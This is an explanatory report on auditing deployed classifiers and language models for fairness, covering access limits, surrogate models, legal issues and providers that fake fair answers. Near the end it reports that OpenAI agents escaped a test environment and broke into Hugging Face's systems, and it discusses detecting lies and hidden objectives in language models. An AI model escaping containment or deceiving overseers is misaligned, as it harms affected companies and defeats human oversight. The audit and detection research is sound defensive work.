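None of these pipelines compared a surrogate's ranking with a language model's guesses or with a list compiled from earlier research. That comparison would show whether the surrogate adds anything, since a list of known problems takes no computing time. Running a small model is cheap, but when a large language model directs the audit, its calls may account for most of the cost, in which case a surrogate saves money only if it shortens the investigation.

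## What access do auditors of deployed classifiers have, and how should they use it?

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues had only black-box access to the commercial moderation services. They used a checklist of faults known from open models to sort the errors.

### What the moderation audits found

The audit covered five services and four datasets with about 105,000 texts in total, roughly half of them hateful. The table gives the error rates on two of the datasets, Civil Comments and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). Most of the abuse in Civil Comments is explicit, while SBIC concentrates on implicit abuse, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation instead of slurs.

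| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

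All five services missed more of the abuse in SBIC than in Civil Comments. Amazon and Perspective did well on Civil Comments but may not do as well on new comments. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, published that dataset. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer), an earlier audit of the other four services, reports a suspicion that Amazon had trained on it. A surrogate can have the same problem. Detoxify, a popular open toxicity classifier, also learned from data that Jigsaw released, so it may agree with these services more closely on Civil Comments than on new comments.

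The errors also differed between groups. The services flagged too many harmless texts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and missed too much abuse of disabled, Asian and Latinx people. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only half were toxic. When Hartmann and colleagues swapped neutral identity terms in otherwise identical sentences, terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores from every service. The word "gay" had an especially large effect, averaging 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased in this test.

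Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% of the false positives were neutral sentences that mentioned an identity, and 9% to 35% were descriptive statements, such as a report that many Americans view Jews unfavourably. Replies to hate speech made up 6% to 9%, and reclaimed slurs up to 10%. Between 19% and 28% of the hateful texts that the services missed were implicit.

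Testing a small open classifier could have led an auditor to most of these kinds of error, since the checklist came from research on such models. It would also have led the auditor to look for some that the services rarely made. Negated sentences such as "Latinos are not less intelligent" accounted for at most 5% of any service's false positives, and unusual spellings for at most 3% of any service's misses. The earlier audit found that the services mostly no longer showed bias against women, another known fault of open models. The auditor also could not have learned from an open model which service had which fault. For example, neutral mentions of an identity caused 27% of Microsoft's false positives but only 6% of Perspective's.

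This comparison probably makes the open models look better than they are, because researchers who work from a checklist of known faults will mostly find those. They marked 9% to 18% of each service's errors as "unsure", and these could include faults that were new to commercial services. They also didn't run a small classifier on the same texts, so nobody can tell how many of the faults it would have predicted.

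### A small gap can hide a bad classifier

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, measured parity gaps in four services: OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai. All four had their largest gaps on comments about sexual orientation. OpenAI's gap there was 0.132, compared with 0.074 for gender, 0.051 for ethnicity and 0.033 for disability.

Google's service came out as the fairest, close to a baseline that labelled comments by coin toss, even though it flagged 58% of the harmless comments in the table above. Flagging most comments about every group leaves little room for a parity gap. Both results also depend on how Achara and Chhabra counted. They treated a comment as unsafe if any of Google's 16 labels scored at least 0.5, and some of those labels may have little to do with safety.

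Hiring tools can look fair for a similar reason. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms on résumés and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. An auditor should therefore report each group's error rates next to the gap, because a surrogate that narrows the uncertainty about the gap won't show that the target performs poorly.

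### Hiring systems

An outsider usually can't send test applications through an employer's software, but can test the language models that such software might use. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back fictitious applicants for real job postings. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively white name, and had it answer "yes" or "no".

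The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every model from 2024 or later either had no significant gap or favoured Black names. Llama 3.1 8B favoured them by 3.01 points, more than any other model, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap.

An auditor who used Llama 3.1 8B as a surrogate for GPT-5.4-mini would use queries to test for a racial bias that the target doesn't show. A larger surrogate could lead an auditor to miss a bias that the target does show, which is worse. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 favoured Black names by 1.60 points, but an auditor who relied on Llama 3.3 70B would have had no reason to test for this bias.

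These gaps are small, so detecting them takes many queries. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, an auditor needs about 4,500 pairs, or 9,000 queries, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one percentage point.

Even a precise result describes only a model with one prompt. A working hiring system also has search filters, employers' requirements and human reviewers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited such a system at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 records of candidates matched to vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Overall, men and women had almost the same outcomes. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, the agency shortlisted women at 0.786 times the rate for men. For non-binary candidates, the ratio to men was 0.295, though this is based on only 285 records.

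Nobody could say how much of this came from the software. The vendor, TalentClue, did not disclose its matching rules to the agency or the auditor, and the agency had no record of the candidates the search left out. An auditor could try to train a surrogate on the records, as Tan and colleagues did with risk scores, but it could not separate the effect of gender from the effect of qualifications because the records contained no skills or work experience.

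### What each limit does to the audit

If a service returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", the auditor can still measure the parity gap and the false positive gap, but not the AUC gap. Bounds like BAFA's become much looser, because with a threshold of 0.5, the label "flagged" allows the surrogate any score from 0.5 to 1, while a returned score would limit it to a band 0.02 wide.

The Claude and GPT-5 models don't provide token probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave them out. An auditor of these models can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, but it takes about 90 repetitions to estimate a probability of 0.6 to within 0.1. Asking the model to state its confidence, as in the BAFA experiment, takes fewer queries. Correcting a surrogate's average requires neither method, because it works with plain labels.

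A classifier may answer the same query differently between runs. In a random sample with one query per text, this variation does not bias the estimated flagging rates or require extra queries. It is more harmful to methods that eliminate candidate models. In the binary search for a lender's threshold, one stray answer makes the auditor search the wrong half of the range, and no later answer within that half can correct the mistake. The variation also makes matched pairs less efficient. If 3% of answers flipped at random in the hiring example, the auditor would need slightly more than twice as many pairs.

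*Silent updates.* The model behind OpenAI's omni-moderation-latest name may change, as Hartmann and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. An auditor can watch for changes by sending the same 200 control comments every day. If an update alters 2% of decisions, there is a 98% chance that at least one control decision will change. If answers already vary between runs, the auditor has to look for more changes than that variation normally produces. After an update, the auditor shouldn't combine old and new answers in one set of constraints, because they come from different models.

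Perspective API stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026, so new auditors lost the chance to use it well before its closure. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to test methods for choosing queries, since they can look up the scores without querying the API. They can test how swapping an identity term changes a score only if the archive contains both versions of the text.

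Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that isn't in its published documentation. If an auditor replaces "Christian" with "Muslim" after that point, the score stays the same and the service looks fair. A surrogate that reads the whole text might predict a difference that Perspective's score cannot show.

Rate limits and prices are rarely an obstacle to a simple audit. At Perspective's standard limit of one query per second, the 43,800 comments in the earlier Hoeffding example would take about twelve hours. *Lost in Moderation* lists prices at which these comments, at 300 characters each, would cost about $13 at Amazon, $18 at Microsoft and $66 at Google. Explaining individual decisions takes far more queries, because the auditor has to test many altered versions of each text. Hartmann and colleagues needed over a million queries for this, even though they examined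 only misclassified texts from two datasets. An auditor could run these queries on a local surrogate instead, but the effects of single words transfer poorly between models.

An auditor's data may lack group labels. In the Barcelona records, 24% of entries had no gender. For one dataset in *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann and colleagues trained a classifier to infer which group each text was about, and it was 78% accurate. Suppose there are two equally large groups and the inferred labels are wrong 22% of the time in each, regardless of what the target decides. The measured gap is then 56% of the true one, so a 10-point gap is measured as 5.6 points. Detecting it takes about three times more queries than with correct labels, and changing the surrogate doesn't fix this. It would be better to correct the labels by hand for the texts that the auditor sends to the target.

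Customers set the score threshold above which a comment is flagged, and their choice can change how fair the classifier is. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective became fairer and Google less fair. If a service returns scores, an auditor can calculate the fairness gap at many thresholds without further queries. The surrogate needs its own threshold, because a score of 0.7 may be common in one model and rare in the other. A reasonable choice is the threshold at which the surrogate flags the same share of comments as the target.

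### Do the terms of service allow a surrogate?

Clause 3.3 of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* prohibits customers from reverse engineering the services. It also prohibits them from using output to develop competing AI models, "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business Terms*, in wording that dates back to 2023, let customers train classifiers on output if they didn't distribute the classifiers or make them commercially available to third parties, but ruled out "model extraction". An auditor needs to check which agreement covers the account and how it defines the exception.

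An auditor who runs an unmodified open model and compares its answers with OpenAI's isn't training anything, so the rule on competing models shouldn't apply. Nor should it apply to using the surrogate's average as a correction. It is less clear whether the rule allows BAFA, which trains its surrogates on the target's scores. If the target were OpenAI's moderation model, the result would be a toxicity classifier, which arguably competes with it. An exception for private classifiers would probably cover the surrogates, but publishing their weights so that others could check the audit might break the exception's conditions. The auditor could publish the code, random seeds and list of queries instead. Training a copy to imitate the target is riskier than BAFA because it looks much more like model extraction.

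A provider may be able to detect such a surrogate. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, developed a test for whether a model was trained on another model's written reasoning. They trained 50 models on the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 50 on reference answers, then measured how well each predicted Qwen's reasoning word by word. The test flagged every suspect model that had learned from Qwen and none of the others, but with only 50 independent models for comparison, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 6%.

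This test is unlikely to detect an auditor's surrogate. A BERT classifier trained on scores doesn't learn to reproduce reasoning, and the provider would need access to the surrogate, which the auditor normally keeps private. The auditor's queries are more likely to cause trouble. Thousands of near-identical comments in the provider's logs could look like an attempt to copy the model, and the provider might suspend the account. Asking for permission avoids this but reveals the audit and gives the provider a chance to prepare special answers.

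### Data protection

Queries can contain personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets stricter conditions for data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, which are attributes that many fairness audits examine. Sending real applications to a model provider also discloses them to another company.

Fictitious applicants, like those of Gao and colleagues, avoid most of the problem. When invented cases are not realistic enough, the auditor can use a surrogate to screen real records on a local machine, find the patterns that seem to matter, and send the company only invented cases with those patterns. The law still applies to the local screening, but the auditor shares fewer people's records. Publication needs similar care. The Perspective archive, for example, contains scores and record identifiers but not the texts.

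### Legal rights of access

Despite the number of new rules, European and American law gives outside auditors limited access. Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. A researcher could use it to ask a social network about its moderation decisions, but it doesn't give anyone the right to send test comments to a separate company that supplies the classifier. *Lost in Moderation* notes that Google has obligations under the Act as a very large platform, while its subsidiary Jigsaw did not have the same obligations for Perspective.

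The EU AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk and requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release. These duties don't apply yet because, according to Galdón-Clavell, a simplification package agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline to 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will let public authorities demand documentation, but not independent auditors.

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues criticise the EU's voluntary code of practice on general-purpose AI for prioritising serious incidents over the cumulative effects of biased outputs. They want model suppliers to disclose who their customers are, and companies that build products on those models to test them for fairness in use. Such disclosures would help an outside auditor find out which model a hiring tool uses and choose a surrogate accordingly.

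New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the audit doesn't have to cover the rest of the hiring process. Outsiders see only what employers publish. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues in which only 5% of covered employers had posted an audit report and 96% of the published audits showed passing ratios. Employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them, so the 96% figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

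Lawsuits can also produce evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over internal records. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### What an audit report should state

Others should be able to repeat the audit or, if the target has changed, see exactly what the result applied to. The report should therefore give:

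- the model's exact version, or its public name if the provider doesn't disclose a version
- the first and last dates of querying, and any changes in the answers to the control comments
- the full prompt, the settings for randomness, the number of texts per request and the decision threshold
- the source and size of the pool, who assigned the group and correctness labels, and how many were missing or inferred
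- the surrogate's name, version and training data, including any answers from the target
- how the surrogate chose the queries, and which hypotheses the auditor had fixed before testing the target
- the surrogate's measured agreement with the target
- the number of queries spent.

A single percentage is not enough to describe how well the surrogate agrees with the target. If each model independently flags 5% of harmless comments, they will still agree on 90.5% of them, almost always because neither flags the comment. For each group, and separately for toxic and harmless comments, the report should state how many comments were flagged by both models, only the target, only the surrogate, and neither. If the target returns scores, the auditor can add the correlation between the two models' scores within each of these categories. The auditor should calculate all of this on texts the surrogate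 was not trained on, preferably a random sample, because queries that the surrogate selected may be unusually easy or hard to agree on.

Raw counts also let readers catch mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* reports that OpenAI's service was 70.3% accurate on the ToxiGen dataset, wrongly flagging 5.6% of harmless texts and missing 33.2% of hateful ones. On a balanced dataset, those two error rates would give an accuracy of about 81%. *Watching the Watchers* puts the share of hateful texts missed at 56.0%, which fits the reported accuracy much better, so the 33.2% is probably a misprint.

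The query count should include pilot runs, repeated questions, control comments and failed requests, since all of them can use up the auditor's budget. An auditor who claims that the surrogate saved queries should also state how many queries a random sample would have needed to reach the same precision, and how many hours of computing the surrogate took.

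## What would more access, data or computing power buy an auditor?

An auditor who can negotiate with a provider might ask for more queries, access to the model's internals, or computing time. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, queries and network size mattered more than access to internals for estimating parity gaps. The experiments also show how much each resource helps and how that changes when the provider gives false answers.

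### Trading one resource for another

Group membership was one of the five inputs to each of the 1,650 small classifiers that served as targets. To produce a wide range of parity gaps, the training rewarded the gap in some classifiers and penalised it in others. The researchers then built the auditing network:

1. They sent n queries to a target, half of them from each group.
2. The auditing network received the queries and the answers, and estimated the target's parity gap.
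3. Training on 1,155 targets with known gaps brought the estimates closer to the truth.
4. The researchers measured the average error on 253 targets that the network had not seen.

They repeated this with 4 to 100 queries, with auditing networks of 500 to 200,000 parameters, and with five levels of access. At the lowest level, the auditing network received only the target's yes-or-no decisions. The next level added the raw score behind each decision, and the last three added the activations of the target's hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

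The researchers then drew curves through the combinations that gave the same error, like contour lines on a map. If a curve connects an audit with many queries and little access to one with few queries and full access, more queries can make up for less access, and vice versa.

| Change | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|
| More queries (for networks of 10,000 parameters or more) | 0.04 to 0.10 |
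| A larger auditing network | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| More access to the target's internals | 0.01 to 0.03 |

More access added little because a parity gap depends only on the target's decisions, and an auditor with black-box access already sees those for the inputs it queries. It doesn't see the decisions on other inputs. Activations might help to predict them, but each further query reveals one directly. With 100 queries and a large auditing network, the decisions alone gave an accurate estimate.

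More computing power would not help an auditor who subtracts one group's share of positive decisions from the other's, because that takes no trained network. The auditing network can improve on subtraction only by using what it learned from the other 1,155 targets. Some of the benefit of a larger network also comes from how the researchers presented the data. In the main results, 100 queries became 5,450 input numbers, so the smallest network had room for only one neuron per layer.

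The reported errors are also lower than a real auditor would typically get, because they come from the best of 64 runs on the test data, and the auditor wouldn't know which run was best.

These targets are very different from a commercial language model. Five synthetic features are much simpler than a reader's comment, and nobody has 1,155 comparable language models with known fairness gaps on which to train an auditing network. The fairness experiment included no language model. Access also stopped at activations. An auditor with the model's weights and enough hardware could run the whole audit pool locally and calculate the model's gap on it exactly. Access to the weights would be valuable mainly for removing the limit on queries.

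### When the provider lies

These results assume that the provider gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else. *Fairwashing* means giving auditors answers that look fairer than those ordinary users get. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) cite a Reuters report of a similar case, in which Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the advertisements that came up.

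A provider may need very few lies. To hide a parity gap that exceeds the permitted limit by some excess, it has to change at least

excess × number of queries about the smaller group

answers. In an audit with 200 comments about each group, two false answers can hide an excess of 0.01.

In their second experiment, Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditing network could tell such answers from honest ones. The simulated provider received one input but returned the target's response to another, chosen to flip the decision while keeping the confidence about the same. When the network saw only decisions, it did no better than chance (AUC about 0.50), because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Training on more queries or using a larger network did not help.

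On average across all query budgets and network sizes, the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 and the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers lose. Together, these gains bring the AUC to about 0.69, which is better than chance but not enough to accuse a company of lying.

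How much access the auditor needs depends on how careful the provider is. When the researchers let the provider pick the nearest input with the opposite decision, without matching the confidence, the raw score was enough for near-perfect detection. But a provider could instead run a second, fairer model just for auditors. Every response would then belong to the right query, so a test for swapped responses would detect nothing, even if the auditor had full access to that second model.

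Even if the provider answers honestly during the audit, it can change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) show in *Fairness Auditing* that more queries reduce the room for such manipulation but don't remove it until they cover every decision the provider could usefully change.

### The surrogate inherits the lie

If a provider answers auditors with a different model from the one it deploys, the surrogate learns to imitate the wrong model. Suppose the deployed model's AUC gap is 0.14, but the model that answers auditors has a gap of 0.02. If BAFA works as intended, its interval narrows around 0.02, and more queries make the auditor more confident in the wrong estimate.

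Active testing and prediction-powered inference both correct for a poor surrogate, but they treat whatever the provider returns as the truth.

Extra data from the provider can mislead an auditor. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could choose a sample of its records that passes a fairness test and still resembles the full dataset. A supervisory authority that holds all the records can test whether the sample is representative, but an outside auditor usually can't.

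### Defences that need no internals

**Pooling ordinary users' queries.** A provider that can't tell auditors from customers can't mislead auditors without also misleading customers. Biswas and colleagues propose that hospitals, employers and civil-society organizations audit a model together, each with its own private queries. For each of the two groups being compared, participants share only how many queries they sent and how many received a positive decision. Adding up these counts gives the same parity gap as a single audit with everybody's queries. Averaging the participants' own gaps would not, because their data can differ so much that some see a gap in the wrong direction.

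This defence assumes that the provider answers the pooled queries like regular traffic. It also creates a new risk that participants secretly working for the provider could invent their counts. In a simple version with 20 honest participants, two dishonest ones were enough to move a gap of −0.23 to within 0.05 of zero, the range that counted as fair.

To limit the damage, Biswas and colleagues spread the audit over many rounds and compare each participant's new counts with that participant's own history. Comparing participants with one another would penalise an honest hospital with unusual patients. They weight the new counts by 1/(1 + S)², where S is the largest deviation from the participant's history, measured in standard deviations and capped at 8. Counts that deviate by three standard deviations therefore get a sixteenth of full weight.

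The researchers tested this on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had to identify people's occupations from biographies. With one to 19 dishonest participants alongside 20 honest ones, the unfair model passed as fair in 97% of audits without the defence and in 3% with it. All the remaining failures occurred where the true gap was 0.063, just over the limit of 0.05.

The weighting can favor a consistent liar over an honest participant, though. Random variation alone gives an honest participant a typical score of about 1.3, and therefore a weight of about a fifth. A participant who invented one set of counts and repeated it every round would soon score close to zero and get almost full weight. Biswas and colleagues argue that such an attacker gives up the ability to respond to the honest results. But the attackers in their main experiments all adapted from round to round, so the tests don't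 show how much harm a consistent liar could do.

Pooling counts also doesn't help to train a surrogate, which needs individual texts with their answers.

**Checking against a second source.** The auditor can compare the answers from an official audit channel with what the public sees. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor needs a second source to detect a provider faking fairness. If the answers from a single channel are fair and consistent, a fair model could have produced them, so the auditor can't tell from them whether the provider is lying.

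The two sources don't have to match perfectly. In a simulation with census data, the researchers' model predicted high incomes for women at only 24% of the rate for men. The provider changed 32% of the negative answers for women in the audit channel, which raised the ratio to the legal threshold of 80%. The auditor cross-checked 127 of 750 queries but had to guess gender from first names, with 94.2% accuracy, so even an honest provider would produce about seven mismatches. The reported detection rate was 70%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Under the researchers' own formula, this provider would produce about 43 mismatches, which would make detection almost certain. The reported rate may be lower because the provider changed answers only for women.

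For a language model, the second source could be an ordinary customer account. The auditor would send the same comments through both accounts and check whether the answers differ more often than the model's normal variation would explain. This works only if both accounts use the same version of the model and the provider doesn't recognise the second one. The auditor must also measure the normal mismatch rate independently, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a provider that can influence that rate can pass off its lies as noise.

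**Hiding the audit among decoys.** Godinot and colleagues propose that the provider answer a large set of queries in advance. The auditor would then retrieve a small part of the answers by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that keeps the provider from learning which ones were retrieved. A regulator would have to impose this scheme, but the provider would reveal no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

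The auditor also needs a few queries whose true answers are already known, for example from the public service. Suppose the provider falsifies two of 400 answers and doesn't know which 50 the auditor can check. The chance of catching at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − 2/400)^50, or about 22%. If the 400 queries are hidden among 2,000, the provider would have to falsify about 219 answers to be 95% sure of passing, according to the researchers' formula, and some of those would almost certainly be among the 50.

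In calculations for credit, reoffending and hate speech datasets, hiding the audit often roughly doubled the probability of detection. On the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the texts, that probability stayed very small even with 50 known answers.

Most of the improvement depends on the provider being cautious. A provider willing to accept roughly even odds of passing would need to falsify only ten of the 2,000 answers. This is 0.5%, the same share as in the ordinary audit, so the known answers would be no more likely to expose the provider.

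**Knowing what an honest model would answer.** The auditor can also check whether the answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who holds a private set of correctly labeled inputs. If a provider changes answers to appear fair, some will usually become wrong, so an error rate above that of a good honest model is a sign of manipulation.

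The benefit of extra queries depends on the task. Tests covered four combinations of task and model, with up to 5,000 queries. For recognising smiles in photographs, the unfairness a provider could hide fell to nearly zero. In the other three cases, the provider could still hide some, however many queries the auditor sent. Honest models all recognise smiles about equally well, so a few extra errors stand out. Toxicity detection is more like the harder tasks, since commercial services had very different error rates on the same comments.

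### Can a trusted small model expose false answers?

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor's prior knowledge gives no protection if the provider has it too, because the provider can look for answers that are both fair and plausible by the auditor's standard, and return those. Their argument explicitly covers publicly available models, which would include most candidates for a surrogate. Using such a model in place of correct labels would therefore not protect the auditor, even if it was never trained on the provider's answers and so couldn't have learned from false ones.

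Keeping the small model private avoids that problem, but the auditor can still miss false answers because the two models also disagree when the provider is honest. Suppose the small model agrees with the honest target on 90% of 400 comments, 200 about each group, and so disagrees on 40. To hide an excess gap of 0.05, the provider changes ten answers. If it picks them without regard to the small model, about nine create new disagreements and one removes an old one, raising the total to 48. Chance alone moves the count by about six in either direction, so the auditor couldn't tell that the provider had changed any answers.

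A provider who knew the small model could deceive the auditor even more effectively. It could falsify only answers on which the two models already disagreed, which would reduce the number of disagreements from 40 to 30 and make the provider look more trustworthy.

The auditor also needs to know how often the small model agrees with the target's true answers, and can't learn that from answers that may be false, so a second source is necessary anyway. The small model could help choose which answers to check against that source first, such as those for comments that it predicted the target would flag but the provider passed. Some checks should still be random, because the provider may lie about comments on which the two models agree.

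### Is black-box access enough?

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. According to Goyal and colleagues, Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the necessary minimum, while Casper and colleagues argue that it is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Both claims can be true. Others hold that the answer depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Companies are the main opponents of deeper access, citing trade secrets and privacy. They have some reason for concern, because outsiders have used even ordinary API access to extract training data and copy models' abilities.

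The case for more access is strongest when the outputs don't contain the evidence. Goyal and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a language model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, and a team with only API access failed. Access also helped in Goyal and colleagues' third experiment, where they trained networks to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, but each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

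But detectors that use a model's internals may not work on new kinds of dishonesty. With full access and the most data, the detectors' AUC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, giving the detector access to hidden layers made it worse. A regulator who required access to activations could still miss a form of fairwashing that nobody had trained a detector to find.

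Deep access can also reduce an auditor's independence. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

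Black-box access is enough to measure a fairness gap if the answers are honest and the auditor can get enough of them. Access to the model's activations would help more with explaining the gap or catching some kinds of false answer. An auditor of a moderation service who could get only one concession should probably ask for a large number of queries through ordinary customer accounts. The large number would make the estimate more precise, and the ordinary accounts would make it harder for the provider to single out the audit.
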